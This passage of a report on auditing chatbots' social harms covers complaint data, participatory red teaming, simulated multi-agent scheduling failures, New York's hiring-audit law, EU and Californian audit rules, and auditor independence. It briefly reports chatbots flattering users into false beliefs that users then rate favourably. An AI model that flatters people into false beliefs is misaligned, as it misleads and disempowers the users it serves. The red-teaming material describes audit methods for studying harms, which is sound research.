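The number of posts about a problem is a poor measure of its importance. The largest category, at 45% of posts, was general frustration, much of it about routine faults. The researchers also checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Their reported accuracy implies that 15 of the accepted posts were irrelevant and one of the rejected posts was relevant. At those rates, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts are irrelevant, and the filter missed roughly 100,000 relevant ones. It would then have found about 80% of the relevant posts, compared with 97% in the balanced sample, but this estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single missed post.

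Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The people who wrote the posts also never agreed to take part in research, so the researchers paraphrased the examples and released only summaries so that readers could not search for the originals.

A more basic problem is that people complain only about harms they notice. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a thumbs-up more often than average. A user may be delighted with a chatbot that has flattered them into a false belief. Relatives sometimes notice harms that the user misses. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 90 of the 185 reports came from someone other than the person affected.

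Reports of serious incidents are an even weaker basis for estimating how often a harm occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. Entries in one incident database implied two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase. A second database, based on news reports, had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and composite stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

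### Testers from the groups concerned

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Without guidance, they tend to return to familiar weaknesses. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by generating each tester's instructions from a template. The instructions specified which of Google's safety rules to make the model break, what kind of use to imitate and how aggressively to try. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations with an unnamed Google model.

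The researchers usually asked people from the targeted group to judge whether the model had broken the rule, but also collected some judgements from outsiders. Members of the group found violations in 50% of the hate speech conversations, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could explain. Testers were not significantly better at provoking the model into attacking their own group than into attacking others.

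A higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent standard for what counts as hateful. The two sets of judges seem to have noticed different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model merely failed to challenge something offensive the tester had written. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and added another judgement, and the researchers kept all three judgements.

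Even a diverse team of testers does not reproduce ordinary use. Weidinger and colleagues compared the subjects of the red team's conversations with those of real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but only 1% of the red team's. Gender and racial bias was the subject of 2% of the flagged conversations and 25% of the red team's. Some difference was inevitable because the red team had instructions to look for bias, but an auditor who relied on either source alone would have missed most of what the other contained.

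The audit is also unpleasant for participants, who have to read abuse aimed at their own group. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time at local living wages, so they had no reason to rush, and let them rest or opt out. These protections add to the cost of an audit that already needs hundreds of people.

### Who decides what to look for

Critics worry that participatory audits can be tokenistic. A company may invite members of an affected group but keep control of the questions and ignore the answers. Part of this criticism applies to *STAR*, because Google's policy defined the violations. However, the participants' judgements changed the result for hate speech by nine percentage points, so their answers were not ignored.

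The way an auditor combines judgements can make participation tokenistic, even if nobody intends it. Suppose five people judge each conversation, one of them from the targeted group, and the majority decides. The group member's vote changes the result only when the other four are evenly split. If each outsider independently flags 41% of conversations, that happens about 35% of the time. Replacing one outsider on an all-outsider panel with a group member who flags 50% would then raise the share of conversations the panel flags by only about three percentage points. An auditor can keep the difference visible by reporting the group's judgements separately.

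In a user-led audit, the affected people choose what to examine. Some of the chats in Moore and colleagues' study came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, which removed identifying details before passing them on. The community gave the researchers more cases to study, but the researchers, who included a psychiatrist, decided which behaviours to label. The study therefore does not show what the community would have found if it had set the questions.

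Rowe and colleagues describe participatory audits as more expensive, narrower and slower than searching social media, but essential for understanding harms in context. They suggest using complaints to decide where to look. For the bank's chatbot, a debt advice charity could supply volunteers, and its clients could also help decide which outcomes count as harmful before the auditor writes any prompts. These might include a tone that makes people too ashamed to ask for help.

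### Harms that no single conversation reveals

Some harms arise only when many systems interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated what happens when people send their own AI agents to compete for something scarce. In 77 scenarios across four settings, the study compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone.

In one setting, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find the displaced patient another time. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did both. Each patient's information arrived in one call in some scenarios and over several in others. In a second setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget, and in a third, programmers' agents shared a queue for testing code. The score in these two settings was the value of the completed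 work as a share of the best possible result. The table shows results for teams whose agents could message one another.

| Setting | Opus 5: one shared agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, information in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, scattered information | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
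| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |

When Sonnet 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient whose information was scattered, they usually offered an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care. An auditor who read only that patient's conversation might therefore see nothing wrong. The auditor would need to see the whole calendar to know that a routine appointment could have been moved to make room.

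In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request, in some cases for a medical reason. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered without reading it first. When a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's overall success rate from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a shared agent, but testing each agent alone would not have revealed the need for these fixes.

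The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the results don't show how often real clinics or customers will face such failures. The simulations also use many tokens, about 3.4 billion to run 74 of the scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents.

Real-world evidence is thinnest at this third level, partly because an effect can be too small to detect in a typical experiment and still matter across a population. Suppose the bank's chatbot raises the share of customers who take out a high-interest loan from 10% to 11%. Among a million customers, that is 10,000 extra loans. An experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, while Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group. The bank could run one that large by giving the chatbot to a random half of its customers first and comparing how much the two halves borrow.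 An outside auditor would need the bank's cooperation to run that trial, and even the bank would learn nothing about borrowers who went to other lenders.

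## What required and commissioned audits have specified

A law or contract can oblige a company to give an auditor records that an outside auditor could otherwise only request. Whoever drafts it has to decide what the auditor examines (a model, a product or an organisation), how much the auditor can see, and how many queries or past decisions the audit must cover. The drafter also has to decide who the client is, how often the audit takes place and what is made public. New York City's law on hiring tools has produced the most evidence about what happens when a law specifies only some of these things.

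### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, so it can cover a language model that scores CVs.

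The law's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor has to report it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
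| White women | 150 | 42 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 80 | 20 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 70 | 14 | 20% | 0.67 |

Grouping the applicants by sex alone would give women a ratio of 0.89, which hides the much lower ratio for Black women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although federal discrimination law still applies. The ratio can also be imprecise. With only 70 Black women among the applicants, the 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.40 to 1.11, so chance could account for the whole difference.

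When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a decision, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will meet no women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits.

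Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, how the auditor gains access, or what evidence to collect. In practice, most auditors use records of real applicants instead of querying the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors used such records in 75% of the published reports they examined.

### What employers published

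In late 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the search and follow-up emails found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Students who found no audit report had clicked through 19 pages on average.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered, and the public cannot check that decision. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations because one gives the score more weight. An employer with no published report might be violating the law or might have no covered tool, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this ambiguity. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

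The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

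Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld unfavorable results. For *Auditing Work* (2024), researchers interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

An employer could have a financial reason not to publish a poor audit result. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs more. *Null Compliance* found what one would expect if employers made this calculation, but it cannot prove that they did.

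Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure differs from the earlier one partly because it counts audits instead of individual ratios, so an audit that reports a dozen ratios is counted if any one of them is below 0.8.

### The data behind the ratios

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies between

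*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower limit applies if all the missing applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit applies if the tool selected all of these applicants. Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2 if the white rate stays at 50%.

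By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. That is still too high for an employer to treat a published ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law lets an auditor use test data when there are too few records for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some cases, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough random scores, every group will have a ratio close to 1, whatever the tool does.

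Employers that use the same tool can also pool their records, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, mostly for tools made by HireVue. Readers could not tell from these reports how any one employer's applicants had fared, even though employers often set different cut-off scores.

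Tools were also hard to follow over time. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024, and some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Without a version number, a reader cannot tell whether a ratio changed because of a new tool or new applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits, with version numbers and dates in a standard format. Many of the weaknesses they found were in audits that followed the law's rules, so stricter enforcement alone would not remove them.

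### Why a selection ratio does not fit a chatbot

An impact ratio requires a pool of candidates, a known demographic group for each candidate, and one outcome they all want. A hiring tool roughly meets these conditions. The bank's chatbot can meet them only when it makes a decision, such as whether to refund a fee, and even then the bank may not know its customers' race. The served model underlying the chatbot has no selection rate until someone gives it a task.

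Customers also ask for different things. If one group more often requests refunds that the bank's rules forbid, its refund rate will be lower even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. The same problem affects records of job applicants, whose qualifications differ. A matched-prompt test avoids it by keeping the request the same for every group, but Local Law 144 doesn't require one.

A ratio of good outcomes can also obscure differences in how often groups experience a rare harm. Suppose 99% of the chatbot's answers to one group are safe, compared with 97% of its answers to another. The impact ratio is 0.98, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the second group receives harmful answers three times as often. A chatbot auditor should therefore report each group's harm rate, the difference between the rates, and the number of answers used to calculate each one.

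### The European Union's two laws

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. The company pays the auditor, who checks whether the company has met its legal duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, children and public debate, so the audits cover social harms. But an auditor can check whether a company has a sound process for managing these risks without running a large experiment on its algorithms. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a large enough platform or search engine.

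The EU's AI Act classes AI used for hiring or for judging creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires providers of these systems to check their data for bias and test the systems. Most of these providers can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. The Act set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

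Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to manage "systemic risks". It defines these risks broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, but the accompanying code of practice concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination by a chatbot could meet the Act's definition, but it is not one of the code's four priorities.

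*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that laws in Europe and the United States are often vague about what it means to audit an AI system. A company can therefore comply with an audit requirement without producing evidence that would reveal unequal treatment.

### California and the White House

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires companies to be audited. One, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

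The full text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets no level of access and no minimum number of queries. Each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods and any changes in its funding. The law does not require it to publish its findings on any particular system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court may consider that an audit took place, but this does not settle the case.

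The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must create a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must give the audited company a signed report, and the public can report misconduct by auditors.

Both California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This resembles a governance audit more than a technology audit. It covers social harms only where another state law requires companies to prevent them.

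One such law is SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later. It applies to companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires operators of these chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits.

Other recent measures apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

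The federal commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire auditors before the standards are ready. The emphasis on internal controls suggests that the first audits will examine how the companies manage safety rather than how their chatbots treat different groups of users.

| Measure | What the auditor examines | Compulsory? | Social harms covered |
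|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The results of a hiring tool | Yes, yearly | Discrimination by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Digital Services Act | A large platform's compliance with the law | Yes, yearly | Several, including harm to children and to fundamental rights |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Internal controls, processes or systems | No | Those covered by other state laws |
| SB 1119 | A companion chatbot operator's compliance with the law | Yes | Harm to children |
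| White House commitments | Probably internal controls | No | Unlikely to be the focus |

None of these measures would require the bank to find out whether its chatbot refunds fees equally. If the chatbot also judged customers' creditworthiness in the EU, the AI Act would treat it as high-risk, but its provider could normally carry out the assessment itself.

### Levels of assurance

An audit can be a week of testing with a company's help or years of close inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels involve more access to non-public information and less trust in the company's own statements.

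| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims on trust and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
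| AAL-4 | Verify claims continuously and rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and purpose, the auditor might see a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's use of computing power or its governance records, and might interview staff. To protect secrets, some auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or redacted version.

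Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot gives equally good financial advice to speakers of every English dialect. An AAL-1 auditor might repeat the provider's test on the version of the chatbot that the provider supplied. An AAL-2 auditor, who has more access, might also look for unfavourable results that the provider left out and ask staff why they chose the dialects they tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena". Social harms fall under two of these. Their examples of emergent social phenomena are addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, and they list false medical information under unintended behaviour. Discrimination could also count as unintended behaviour, but their summary doesn't list it among the examples.

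An assurance level measures how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, not how much the audit covers. An AAL-2 audit of a developer's defences against hackers would provide no evidence about biased answers. Good evidence of bias does not always require a high level, since an outsider can find unequal treatment with matched prompts. The higher levels matter more when the auditor is trying to find out whether the company knew about the problem and concealed it.

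### When a provider audits itself

Brundage and colleagues warn against letting companies assess themselves. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, which compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names, is one of the better examples of a self-audit. OpenAI set the questions and published the results, and its researchers had a large collection of real conversations that no outsider could get.

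This access made the study more realistic than most outside audits, but it makes the main result difficult to check because other researchers can reuse the method but cannot rerun it on the same conversations. OpenAI limited the study mostly to English, to names associated with men or women, and to four racial or ethnic groups. The language model that compared the answers agreed with human raters less often about racial stereotypes than about gender stereotypes, so the findings on race are less certain.

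OpenAI varied only users' names. Tonneau and colleagues later found that dialect and explicit statements of race often changed a model's answers in ways that names did not. An independent auditor with the same access could have tested other signals on the same conversations, or at least confirmed the figures.

### Who pays the auditor

An outside auditor who depends on the company for income may also be reluctant to report bad news. SB 813 lets a designated organisation accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a disappointed company can still hire a different auditor the next year.

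California's legislature weakened the rules on auditors changing jobs as it revised AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. It also forbids an audit when the auditor has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which leaves more to judgement than a fixed waiting period.

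There is some reason to worry that paid auditors favour their clients. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditing firm declared whether tools had "passed" its audits, but found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This does not prove favouritism, because employers may have chosen not to publish audits that their tools failed.

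Public funding would remove auditors' dependence on the company, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise or can act quickly enough. They favour private auditors, commercial and non-profit, under independent oversight, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. A regulator could, for example, collect a standard fee from each company and choose the auditor itself. SB 813 doesn't do this, so a company that wants an audit can still choose who conducts it.

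The contract can restrict an auditor as much as the payment does. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact the report. Under terms like these, even an honest and well-paid investigator may be unable to publish the most important finding.

### Are there enough auditors?

New York's law created a small market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and three firms produced 56% of the reports. Calculating an impact ratio also takes far less skill than examining a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues accept that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a drop in quality, and suggest that firms form consortia, since few have expertise in both security and social harms. They also want to automate as much of the work as possible.

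Registration could help buyers avoid incompetent auditors, but it could keep small organisations out of the market if the fees are too high or the paperwork is too demanding. The software trade association BSA objects that it is too early for California to create its own scheme. Xinhua reports that the association expects state rules to conflict with national and international standards still in development. OpenAI supported both of California's laws and asked Congress for compulsory national safety requirements.

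The legislature met part of BSA's objection before it passed SB 813. Amendments on 24 August removed a proposed state AI safety commission and a plan for the state to write minimum standards. They also made clear that audits were optional. The agency must consider existing standards and, where practicable, accept audits that companies have already had for similar purposes. These changes reduce the risk of conflicting rules, but they leave California with a system for approving auditors whom few companies have to hire.

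### Legal protection for uninvited auditors

Much of the evidence about chatbots' social harms comes from researchers no company hired. California's new rules probably don't cover them. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts a covered audit on behalf of a third party, and a covered audit concerns the controls a company needs to comply with the law. An academic who sends matched prompts to a chatbot for a study fits neither part of that definition well. They probably don't need to register, but they gain no protection either.

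Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not stop employees from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or punish them for doing so. Researchers who audit a model without the provider's invitation face a different risk, because the provider's terms of service may forbid automated queries. In 2020, in a case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a US federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

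Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to suspend the accounts of, or take legal action against, researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Because an attacker could pose as a researcher, they suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet applicants, so that companies would not have to choose their own critics. The promise would matter most for tests that deliberately provoke harmful answers, since a provider's automated defences are most likely to flag these as abuse.

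Companies may want legal protection as well. *Null Compliance* notes that US federal agencies have not said whether an employer that publishes an audit under a local law will be protected if the results suggest discrimination. Such protection would encourage employers to publish unfavourable results, but if it were too broad, it would stop rejected applicants from using those results in court. A narrower rule could protect an employer only while it corrects the fault, and still let applicants claim for harm that has already happened.
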